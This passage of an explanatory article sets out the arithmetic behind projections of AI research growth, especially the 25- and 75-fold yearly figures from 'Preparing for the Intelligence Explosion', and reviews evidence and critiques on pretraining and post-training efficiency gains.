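# How post-training gains compound with pretraining scaling in projections of AI research growth

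## The calculation behind 75-fold yearly growth in AI research effort

Projections of AI research growth are estimates of how fast the research work done by AI systems will increase. Forecasters usually make them by multiplying yearly growth factors for the computing used in training, improvements in training methods, improvements made to models after their main training, and the hardware available to run finished models. The best-known projection is in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a March 2025 paper by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. The paper puts the growth at 25-fold a year or more, and at 75-fold when it includes gains made after the main training. For human researchers, it uses a figure of about 4% a year.

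The arithmetic is simple multiplication. Most of the difficulty is in understanding what the factors represent and when they can validly be multiplied.

### Training and effective compute

These systems are mostly large language models, programs that read and write text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers make them in two stages. In pretraining, traditionally the larger stage, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of data. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to make the model more capable or useful. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. It also includes changes that leave the model itself untouched, such as better prompts, access to tools, and scaffolding, which is software that splits a job into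 steps and feeds the results back to the model. Inference is running the trained model. All of this takes compute, meaning the computing work, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or more loosely the hardware that does it.

The paper first calculates the yearly growth in effective compute for training the best models. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. Since 2010 the physical compute in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year; Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such trends, puts the figure for frontier language models since 2020 at roughly fivefold. Researchers also find better model designs and training recipes, so each year it takes about a third as much compute to reach the same level of performance, a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency. (For pretrained models, performance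 is usually measured by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.) A developer with 4.5 times last year's compute can therefore train a model that would have taken 4.5 × 3 = 13.5 times last year's compute with last year's methods. MacAskill and Moorhouse round this down to "over 10x". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives fivefold growth for compute and two- to sixfold for algorithms, which multiply to between 10- and 30-fold.

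Post-training then contributes a further factor of three, based on an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic. This is a compute-equivalent gain, meaning the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match the improvement. With it, the best models improve as if physical training compute were growing "more than 30x" a year. The unrounded figure is 13.5 × 3 = 40.5.

MacAskill and Moorhouse test the arithmetic on two OpenAI models, GPT-2 and GPT-4. GPT-2, from 2019, wrote grammatical text with little meaning, while GPT-4, from 2023, could answer questions about law and science. GPT-4 took roughly 10,000 times as much physical compute to train. Threefold yearly gains in algorithms over four years would add a factor of about 80, but they reduce this to between 5 and 50, because GPT-3, the model in between, included few algorithmic advances and because GPT-4 reportedly finished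 training well before its release. They settle on a gap in effective compute of between 100,000 and a million. Threefold yearly post-training gains over the 2.75 years between GPT-3 and GPT-4 multiply that by about 20, bringing the total close to ten million. By the two researchers' own estimate, applying the yearly factor for algorithms mechanically overstated the gain by a factor of 1.6 to 16, even for a past period that anyone can look up.

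### From better models to more research

Effective training compute describes the quality of the best model, while the second product measures how much work all the models can do together. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this AI research effort and express it as the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. In their baseline, it depends on how much hardware is available for inference and on inference efficiency, which is how much work of a fixed quality a model does per unit of inference compute.

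MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that inference efficiency grows about tenfold a year, based partly on falling prices. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5. By early 2025 a model with a better score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost around $0.04, a 500-fold drop. That works out to about eightfold a year over a full three years, or about fifteenfold a year over the roughly 27 months between the two prices. The rate depends even more on the level of performance, and Epoch AI finds that the price of a fixed level has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Prices can also fall without any gain in efficiency, because chips get cheaper or sellers accept thinner margins. MacAskill and Moorhouse also support their estimate with a rough rule that doubling effective training compute halves the cost of inference, which "Converting better models into AI research labour"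 examines.

The calculation uses 2.5-fold a year for hardware growth. The combined computing power of Nvidia's AI chips in use has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, and if developers keep dividing their compute between training and inference in the same proportion, the inference part grows as fast as the whole. Revenue data suggest a slightly higher rate of 2.7-fold, because AI companies' sales were growing two- to threefold a year while each dollar bought about 1.35 times as much computation as the year before. The 2.5-fold figure also matches later data from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which show that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The same collection reports that over one recent year the capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold while raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, so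 a count of operations can miss a good part of what new hardware adds. Anyone who replaced 2.5 with 4.6 would also have to check that the tenfold fall in prices did not already include the difference.

The paper's main estimate is that research effort grows 10 × 2.5 = 25-fold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the larger figure only a few lines, noting that the main estimate leaves out the "purported" threefold gain from post-training. Their baseline turns all progress in training into more efficient inference, so if post-training raises the growth of effective training compute from 10-fold to 30-fold, research effort grows 30 × 2.5 = 75-fold. If they had used the unrounded 13.5 instead of 10 throughout, the two results would have been about 34-fold and 101-fold.

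The multiplication in that last step hides a difficulty. Many post-training advances are described as making better use of more inference compute, by having the model reason longer before it answers. Such an advance improves the model but also increases the compute needed for each answer. It may well be worth as much as a threefold increase in training compute, but without further argument it can't be counted as a threefold increase in the number of copies that the same hardware can run.

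### Why the factors multiply

Write $E$ for AI research effort, $C$ for the inference compute available, $s$ for the share of it that goes to research, and $q$ for the research work that one unit of compute yields. Then

$$E = s \times C \times q$$

and if $C$ grows 2.5-fold in a year and $q$ tenfold, with $s$ unchanged, $E$ has to grow 25-fold. Picture 2.5 times as many machines, each running ten copies of a model where it used to run one. Somebody who added the two factors and got 12.5 would be leaving out most of the extra copies on the extra machines.

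The gains from hardware and inference efficiency therefore multiply by definition. But pretraining and post-training both act on $q$, so whether a tenfold gain from one and a threefold gain from the other combine to give a thirtyfold gain is an empirical question. The two gains might overlap, or each might make the other more valuable.

Logarithms turn these products into sums. The natural logarithms of 10 and 2.5 are 2.30 and 0.92, which add up to 3.22, the logarithm of 25. Adding the logarithm of 3, which is 1.10, gives 4.32, the logarithm of 75. The doubling time in years is the logarithm of 2 (0.693) divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

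| Quantity | Growth per year | Natural logarithm | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5-fold | 1.50 | 5.5 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | 1.10 | 7.6 months |
| Post-training | 3-fold | 1.10 | 7.6 months |
| Inference efficiency | 10-fold | 2.30 | 3.6 months |
| Inference compute | 2.5-fold | 0.92 | 9.1 months |
| AI research effort without post-training | 25-fold | 3.22 | 2.6 months |
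| AI research effort with post-training | 75-fold | 4.32 | 1.9 months |
| Human researchers | 1.04-fold | 0.04 | 17.7 years |

On this scale, post-training looks much smaller than it does in the headline figure. Tripling the yearly factor from 25 to 75 raises the exponential growth rate by about a third and shortens the doubling time from 2.6 months to 1.9. The gap still grows over time. After two years, total growth is 625-fold at the lower rate and 5,625-fold at the higher one, which is nine times as much.

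The same method can relate factors that grow at different rates. Training compute, growing 4.5-fold a year, takes 1.53 years to grow tenfold (2.30 divided by 1.50). In that time, algorithmic efficiency, growing threefold a year, improves 5.4-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this ratio to calculate how much algorithmic progress would accompany a given increase in hardware.

Economists often report growth in log points, a logarithmic unit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026), for example, cites growth in OpenAI's staff of 0.85 log points a year, or about 2.3-fold. The main estimate it cites for inference efficiency, which excludes improvements in hardware, is 1.17 log points a year, or 3.2-fold. That estimate comes from a small set of openly available models over a short period, so, like the price of GPT-3.5, it is not conclusive. But an error in any one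 factor changes the product by the same proportion, so replacing MacAskill and Moorhouse's 10 with 3.2 reduces the 25-fold figure to 8-fold.

### The conditions in the footnotes

MacAskill and Moorhouse attach several conditions to the calculation, most of them in footnotes. One is that the share of inference spent on research, $s$ in the formula, stays roughly constant. The web version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* does not assume that most AI resources will go to research, only "some significant fraction". However, Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about once a month, which would be a 4,096-fold rise if it continued for a year. Inference hardware doubles about every nine months, so much of the rise must come from a growing share, at least at OpenAI. While the share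 is growing, research effort can grow faster than the 25-fold calculation allows, but this extra growth has to end because the share cannot exceed 100%.

The calculation also assumes that additional inference compute goes into running more copies of a model, with the compute per copy held fixed. Developers could instead let each AI researcher think for longer, an alternative the paper mentions. Compute used for longer thinking can't also run more copies, so a projection can count the benefit of either one or of a mixture, but not the full benefit of both.

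They seem least sure of a third condition, that research effort rises in line with the number of copies. They call it reasonable and add that "there is room for disagreement here". They worry that it makes the result too low, because developers could use better training to make models smarter as well as cheaper, and a smarter model may be worth more than many copies of a weaker one. Their example is the 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands of voters with four world-class players suggesting moves.

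Tadepalli starts from the same observation but doubts that research effort rises in proportion to the number of copies. If it did, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models, and Tadepalli finds this implausible. In Tadepalli's model, extra copies help only with the tasks AI can already do, and the tasks it cannot do increasingly hold back the rest. The Kasparov game is therefore a reason to think that abler models would push growth above 25-fold, but equally a reason to doubt that 25-fold growth in copies means 25-fold growth in research effort, so long as the copies are less capable than the researchers they stand in for. The assumption that it does is safest when one copy can do roughly what one human researcher can.

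The remaining condition limits how far the factors can be extrapolated. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the training gains as *marginal*, meaning that they are what a further increase in scale or algorithmic efficiency adds, given the present mix of inputs. Because these inputs complement each other, a single factor cannot be extrapolated over many orders of magnitude while the others stay fixed. If pretraining slows down, then, the threefold gain from post-training cannot be extrapolated far on its own. In the web version, they report signs that returns to scaling pretraining are diminishing faster than before, while a larger share of the improvement comes from training models to reason, largely by reinforcement learning. They expect those gains to slow eventually too, in line with the total compute available for training.

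### What the 75 refers to

If present trends last until human parity, AI research effort would be growing 75-fold per year around that time. Human parity is the point at which total AI research effort equals total human research effort, so AI contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would.

Growth in AI research effort raises the combined human and AI total far more once AI effort has reached parity with human effort. If AI effort starts at 1% of the human total, a year of 25-fold growth takes it to 25%, and the combined total rises by about 28%. If the two start at parity, AI effort grows from 1 unit to 25 while human effort grows from 1 to 1.04, so the combined total is 13 times what it was. With 75-fold growth in AI effort, it would be 38 times.

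The 75-fold figure measures yearly growth in AI research effort, not the ability of any single system. The baseline's 25-fold growth would follow from cheaper and more numerous copies even if every model stayed exactly as good as it is today, so "75x" does not describe an AI 75 times as good as a human researcher. It does not describe the speed of technological progress either, because research effort is an input, and doubling it generally less than doubles the rate of discovery.

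Research effort also differs from running time, which is much easier to count. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had still been below the humans'. If running time measured research effort, the agents' contribution at OpenAI would have overtaken the humans' that summer. But high-level planning made up only a minimal part of the agents' output, and people still set the priorities. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a human four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to lag behind such counts.

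MacAskill and Moorhouse write that AI research effort grows at least 600 times faster than human research effort. They calculate this in a footnote by dividing the yearly growth in AI effort, 2,400% (a 25-fold increase), by the 4% yearly growth in human effort. This is correct as a ratio of yearly percentages, but the ratio changes with the length of the period, and the same growth measured over two years would give a number much bigger than 600. Comparing doubling times instead, 2.6 months for AI effort and 17.7 years for human effort, gives a ratio of about 82. The AI figure also includes every gain in efficiency, while the human figure leaves out any gains researchers make by using better tools.

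The choice of scale affects one of their conclusions, that total research labour would still grow far more rapidly than before even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. If the slowdown divides the percentage growth rate by 100, 2,400% a year becomes 24%, well above the 4% they assume for human researchers, and the conclusion holds. If it instead makes each doubling take 100 times as long, the logarithmic growth rate falls to 0.032, or about 3.3% a year. That is slightly below the human rate, so the argument fails.

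Popular accounts tend to repeat the number without its conditions. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, opens by saying that the number of AI models "we can run" is increasing 25-fold a year, "500X as fast" as the number of human researchers. That is close to the paper's claim about how many copies the hardware could support at a fixed level of ability. The summary then calls the models "AI researchers" and says their number "has been growing 25x per year". This turns a conditional statement about the future into a report on the past, though the next lines restore the condition that AI must first reach human capabilities. The summary omits the constant share and the proportionality between copies and effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse are partly responsible, because they write in their conclusion that the effective cognitive labour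 of AI models is currently growing "more than twenty times over, every year", and a reader who starts there will see none of the footnotes.

### What there is to check

Anyone who wants to test the 75-fold figure, or build a better one, has to work through the following questions.

- How fast are training compute and algorithmic efficiency in pretraining growing, and how wide is the uncertainty around each?
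- Where does the threefold yearly gain from post-training come from, and do measurements support it?
- Do the gains from pretraining and post-training multiply in full, or has some of the improvement gone into both factors?
- How do developers divide compute among training, experiments and running models? The same chip cannot do all three at once.
- How many more copies, or how much abler ones, does a given improvement in training buy, and how much research do they add?
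- For how many years can each factor keep its pace, and what range does the product have when every factor has a range of its own?
- What does more research effort do to the speed of AI progress? Much turns on the returns to research, $r$, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. In the simplest models an $r$ above one leads to a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress on a fixed stock of hardware.
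- If a company or a government paused training, capped it, or moved the compute to other uses, which of the factors would stop growing and which would carry on?
- How do the projections of 2025 compare with what has happened since?

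## Estimating the yearly gain from pretraining

The projection takes two factors from pretraining, the growth of physical training compute and the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Researchers can estimate the compute used to train each model and track its growth. They have to infer gains in algorithmic efficiency from how well models perform, and published estimates of those gains range from about 1.1-fold to about 300-fold a year.

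### Training compute

AI companies rarely publish how much compute they used to train a model, so outsiders estimate it. One way is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network) by the number of tokens of text the model was trained on, then by six, which gives roughly the number of operations used in training. The yearly growth in compute is then calculated from the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of these estimates against release dates.

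The 4.5-fold figure covers the largest runs since 2010, and the estimate for recent years alone is much less certain. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a 90% interval of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold for 2022–2024. Multiplying by threefold algorithmic progress gives a range of 4.5-fold to 35-fold for yearly growth in effective compute. The figures for the largest recent runs are mostly informal guesses. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that some of those guesses may rely on other estimated trends, including the trend in algorithmic efficiency. If so, multiplying the two factors uses some of the same assumptions twice.

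The estimate is steadier over a longer window. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, still shows the fivefold yearly growth, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold, and a total increase of about 10,000-fold since 2020. It also shows training costs growing 3.5-fold a year and AI chips delivering 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year. Multiplying those two rates gives 5.2, so the figures are at least consistent.

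Part of this growth came from longer training runs, which will soon stop getting longer. Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier models has grown 1.4-fold a year, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. If the trend continues, developers will reach that limit around 2027. Without longer runs, fivefold yearly growth would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless developers add chips faster to compensate. There may already have been a lull. In mid-2026 the largest run that Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Outsiders can't easily tell whether companies had stopped scaling up or had only become more secretive.

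### From scaling curves to a yearly rate

Measuring algorithmic efficiency is, in principle, a simple experiment.

1. Train a series of models with the old algorithms, each on more compute than the last, and record how well each performs.
2. Fit a scaling curve through the results. It usually has the form $L = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$, where $L$ is the loss, $C$ the compute, and $E$ the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, because text is never fully predictable.
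3. Train a model with the new algorithms, and find the point on the old curve with the same performance.
4. Divide the compute at that point by the compute the new model used.

If the ratio is nine and the two sets of algorithms are two years apart, the yearly gain is the square root of nine, or threefold.

Hardly anyone outside the leading companies can afford to do this at the frontier, so most published estimates work backwards from existing models. The threefold figure in the projection comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study led by Anson Ho. Ho and colleagues collected results for hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted dozens of statistical models to them. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year and about 22,000-fold over the whole period.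 The 95% interval, recalculated on newer data, runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The study covers only pretraining.

Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also by Ho and colleagues, puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale of capability, which allows comparison between models that were never run on the same tests. Its main method gives sixfold a year, ordinary regression gives 20-fold, and direct comparison of individual models gives about tenfold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, cites the sixfold figure and gives a range of three- to sixfold for training. Its calculation uses the low end of that range, multiplying 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which the report rounds down to ten. That product describes all AI hardware, not the largest training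 run, so its closeness to MacAskill and Moorhouse's "over 10x" is partly a coincidence.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher fits a trend line to models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model. The training compute needed for a given capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year along that line.

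In February 2026, Ho reviewed all of these in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and called the evidence "pretty shoddy". Ho's best guess is a tenfold gain per year from all training, including post-training.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2024 study) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 2 to 50 (95%, across model families) |
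| MIRI | Catch-up, including post-training, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold; overall guess 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates largely measure different things. The 2024 study measures how well a pretrained model predicts text. Scher compares the benchmark scores of finished models, so a gain from post-training shows up as more efficient training. In the projection, neither Scher's figure nor Ho's tenfold can be multiplied by a separate threefold factor for post-training, because that would count the same improvement twice.

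Scher also measures how fast followers catch up with the best models, which is easier than improving on them. A follower can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, for about 3% of the training compute. Published compute figures normally leave out the compute used to train the teacher. As Epoch AI's Anson Ho points out, distillation lets developers reach an old level of capability with little compute, but it does not let a developer with the largest existing budget go beyond that level. Catch-up rates are therefore too high to use for projecting how fast the best models improve.

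Estimates also suffer from a shortage of data. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Ho notes that a line through those two points implies an improvement of 5¹² a year, or about 244 million-fold. That number is not credible, and lines through four or five models have the same problem to a lesser degree. Statistical models of hundreds of systems give more stable estimates but require stronger assumptions. The 2024 study assumed that every laboratory had equally good algorithms at any given date. Parker Whitfill, an economist, has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this criticism of his own study "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

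Better data may account for much of what these studies call algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), while admitting that the post offers no detailed evidence and is "theoretically just vibes". Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often machine-written text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they spend billions of dollars on it. Ho finds the argument plausible, partly because capabilities rose during 2025 without much growth in training compute. Better data would also make the very high estimates of yearly progress less surprising. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so tenfold yearly progress would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient, but the differences in their designs don't seem large enough to explain that gain.

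### Algorithms that need scale

Another explanation for the large numbers matters more for the projection, because it concerns how the gains are multiplied. The usual calculation treats an algorithmic improvement as a fixed multiplier that is the same for small and large models. Some improvements work this way, but others do little in small models and a great deal in large ones.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest essay for Epoch AI, reports an early attempt to separate advances that work at any scale from those whose gains depend on the amount of compute. Henry Josephson's team at the University of Chicago's XLab added well-known improvements to a scaled-down GPT-2 with 165 million parameters and measured the compute-equivalent gain of each. Three improvements that work at any scale, including a method of keeping the numbers inside the network in a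 stable range, together gave a 3.5-fold gain. The transformer, the 2017 network design used in nearly all current language models, gives a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale, according to earlier studies. Josephson estimates that such compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain. However, the team tested only one size of model and took its evidence about large scales from the literature.

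In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained models at many sizes to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They began with a small modern transformer and swapped out its components one at a time, measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components were worth less than a factor of two. The individual gains over the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the team measured only a 7.9-fold gain when it tested the changes together. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they could not test, the total stayed below 100-fold, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

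They then trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, none larger than 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling curve to each family. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With these exponents, halving the part of the loss that training can remove takes about 1,700 times as much compute for a transformer and about 31,000 times as much for an LSTM. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale, from 7.9-fold at the weaker of two performance levels within the experiments to 29-fold at the stronger one, and to an estimated 77-fold at the compute budgets of 2017, based on the fitted curves. Removing the components that researchers had added since 2017 hardly changed the slope of the transformer's curve.

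The gain from one other change also depended on scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with a growing budget to spend most of it on bigger models. Two years later the "Chinchilla" study from DeepMind showed that model size and training data should grow equally. The earlier advice made little difference in small models, but correcting it brought a gain of about 3.7-fold at the scale of 2023.

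Extrapolated to a 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the combined gain is 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. A developer who had stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold, which is smaller than the hardware gain from ten years of Moore's law.

The reliability of this estimate depends on a long extrapolation, because the LSTM experiments stop below 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude short of the target. When Gundlach and colleagues change the gap between the two slopes by 25% up or down, keeping the curve fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Over eleven years, that is 1.8- to 2.6-fold a year, so the yearly rate varies much less than the total. If the curve is not fixed there, the total ranges from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. Few people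 have tried to train large LSTMs, so someone might also find better settings for them. The study includes no experiments on data and stops at 2023, before reasoning models.

Gundlach and colleagues may, if anything, understate how much efficiency gains depend on scale. They count mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token passes through only part of the network, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay by James Tillman, cites two studies that found gains of sevenfold and 20-fold, growing with compute. Using the first version of Gundlach's numbers, Tillman also calculates that if training compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP between 2017 and 2025, efficiency would have risen 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every seven. Nearly all of that 155-fold gain again comes from the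 transformer.

### What this does to the product

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that measured algorithmic progress depends on which design is used as the reference. In a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that are identical except that each uses more compute than the last, efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. An analyst who keeps an old design as the reference can therefore go on measuring rapid algorithmic progress for years after researchers have stopped finding anything new.

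For the projection, write the algorithmic gain as $A(C,t)$, since it depends on compute as well as on the date. Its growth then has two parts:

$$\frac{d\ln A}{dt} = \frac{\partial \ln A}{\partial t} + \varepsilon\,\frac{d\ln C}{dt}$$

The first part is what new ideas would add at constant compute. The second is what existing ideas gain from being used at larger scale. The

 elasticity $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which $A$ rises through this second part when compute rises by 1%. Suppose that algorithms improve threefold a year while compute grows 4.5-fold, and that half of the threefold gain (in logarithms) comes from scale. Then $\varepsilon$ is about 0.37. Freezing compute would cut algorithmic progress from threefold to 1.7-fold a year, and growth in effective compute from 13.5-fold to 1.7-fold. Simply dividing 13.5 by 4.5 would give threefold, because it ignores the algorithmic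 gains that depend on scale.

The estimate of 4.5 × 3 still holds as a description of the past, when compute did grow 4.5-fold a year. Forecasters make an error when they change one factor and leave the other alone. The baseline is also not very sensitive to the choice between the 2024 study and Gundlach's reconstruction. Replacing 3 with 2.1 gives a product of 9.5, close to the ten that MacAskill and Moorhouse use after rounding down.

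### Holding compute fixed

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has tried to work out how large the error is for the case where it matters most, a software intelligence explosion, in which compute barely grows. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show the method. A company trains its best model of 2025 on 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026, with newer algorithms, on 3 × 10²⁵. To match the 2026 model, the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶. The usual calculation gives

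$$\frac{10^{26}}{3\times10^{25}} \approx 3.3,$$

which Davidson rounds to threefold. But the new algorithms had the benefit of three times as much compute, and during a software intelligence explosion they would not. So the company should train the 2026 algorithms on the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ and see how far up the old curve the result lies. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match this smaller model, the gain is

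$$\frac{2.5\times10^{25}}{10^{25}} = 2.5.$$

The logarithm of the corrected gain is about three quarters of the logarithm of the original gain, and an estimate of the returns to research, $r$, would also shrink by about a quarter.

Davidson thinks the correction needed in practice is small because companies probably measure algorithmic gains often. The distortion is large when compute grows a lot between an algorithm's discovery and its measurement. In another of his hypothetical examples, a company discovers mixture of experts at 10²² FLOP but measures the benefit at 10²⁵, where the gain has grown from 1.1-fold to fourfold. If a company instead compares its current algorithms with those of a few months ago, compute has had little time to grow (at fivefold a year, it grows 1.5-fold in a quarter). Both sets of algorithms also include the transformer, so its growing lead over the LSTM doesn't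 affect the result.

If Davidson has guessed companies' habits correctly, this is a good argument about their internal figures, such as the rumoured tenfold yearly gains he mentions. It is much weaker when applied to the threefold figure in the 75-fold projection, which comes from a study spanning eleven years of rapid scaling.

His calculation also takes the new algorithms as given, but a company with fixed compute might never have found them. Josephson argues that some of the best ideas look useless or even harmful in small models, so researchers who cannot run large experiments may discard them. Davidson had earlier replied that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress had not slowed even though fewer groups could afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, enough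 to reveal many effects of scale. If so, finding new algorithms depends on how much compute is left for experiments, even if the final training run never gets bigger.

The evidence that would decide between them is inside AI companies, as Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) notes, and Davidson wants the companies to publish it. What they have released so far is suggestive at best. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that in OpenAI's record of 13 models, pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, but loss can fall because of more compute as well as better algorithms. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on 4 December 2026 that better algorithms were behind much of the recent rise in capabilities, according to the Taiwanese newspaper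 Liberty Times (自由時報, *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*, 2026). Davidson's correction would require a company to release last year's scaling curve and the performance of this year's algorithms on last year's budget. Repeating the comparison at several smaller budgets would show how quickly the gain shrinks with scale.

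## Estimating the yearly gain from post-training

The estimate of a threefold yearly gain from post-training comes from a footnote in a company's safety policy. It has weaker support than estimates of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining, which vary widely but are fit to data on existing models.

### Anthropic's informal estimate

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) is a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It lists capabilities that would require the company to tighten its security, including the ability to accelerate AI development dramatically. To define a dramatic acceleration, Anthropic estimates the normal pace between 2018 and early 2024 by multiplying yearly gains of 4.2-fold from training compute, 2.8-fold from algorithmic efficiency and threefold from post-training (footnote 23, p. 16). The product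 is about 35-fold a year. The threshold is two years of such growth in one year, or 35², which Anthropic rounds to 1,000-fold.

The footnote links the first two factors to research by Epoch AI. Beside the third, Anthropic wrote only "informal estimate".

That is good enough for a tripwire, but elsewhere in the same policy Anthropic treats the size of post-training gains as unknown. The policy calls for a new assessment when a model's effective compute has grown fourfold, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements have accumulated. Anthropic counts the improvements in calendar time "since we do not yet have a metric" for their effect. At threefold a year, six months of them would be worth a factor of 1.7, which Anthropic could have multiplied into effective compute if it trusted the estimate in its own footnote.

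Later versions of the policy add no evidence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from March of that year, makes the acceleration a separate threshold and keeps the calendar rule for the same reason. The contents list of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer includes the appendix on detailed thresholds, which contained the 35-fold calculation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was "maybe ~4x/year", as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes him. His guess is not specific to post-training, but if he meant to include it, his figure is less than half of the 2.8 × 3 = 8.4 in the footnote.

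Anson Ho of Epoch AI says the threefold figure is the main estimate he knows of, but he doubts that Anthropic meant it to be taken seriously. He adds that there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out a reliable trend.

Anthropic's average also describes a different period from the one it now helps to project. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, quotes Amodei describing 2020 to 2023 as years of scaling up pretraining with "a tiny bit of other training on top", and reinforcement learning (RL) as a new focus of scaling in 2024. The average ends just as that change begins, so even if it was right for its own period, it could be much too low or much too high for the years since.

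### Expressing an improvement as training compute

Replacing the guess with a measurement requires a common scale for a better prompt, a web browser and a round of RL. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes the compute-equivalent gain. As with pretraining algorithms, one uses the scaling curve of models without the technique to find how much training compute would match the improved model's performance.

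Performance here usually means a benchmark score, which cannot go above 100%, so the scaling curve is S-shaped. A common choice is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\log_{10} C$$

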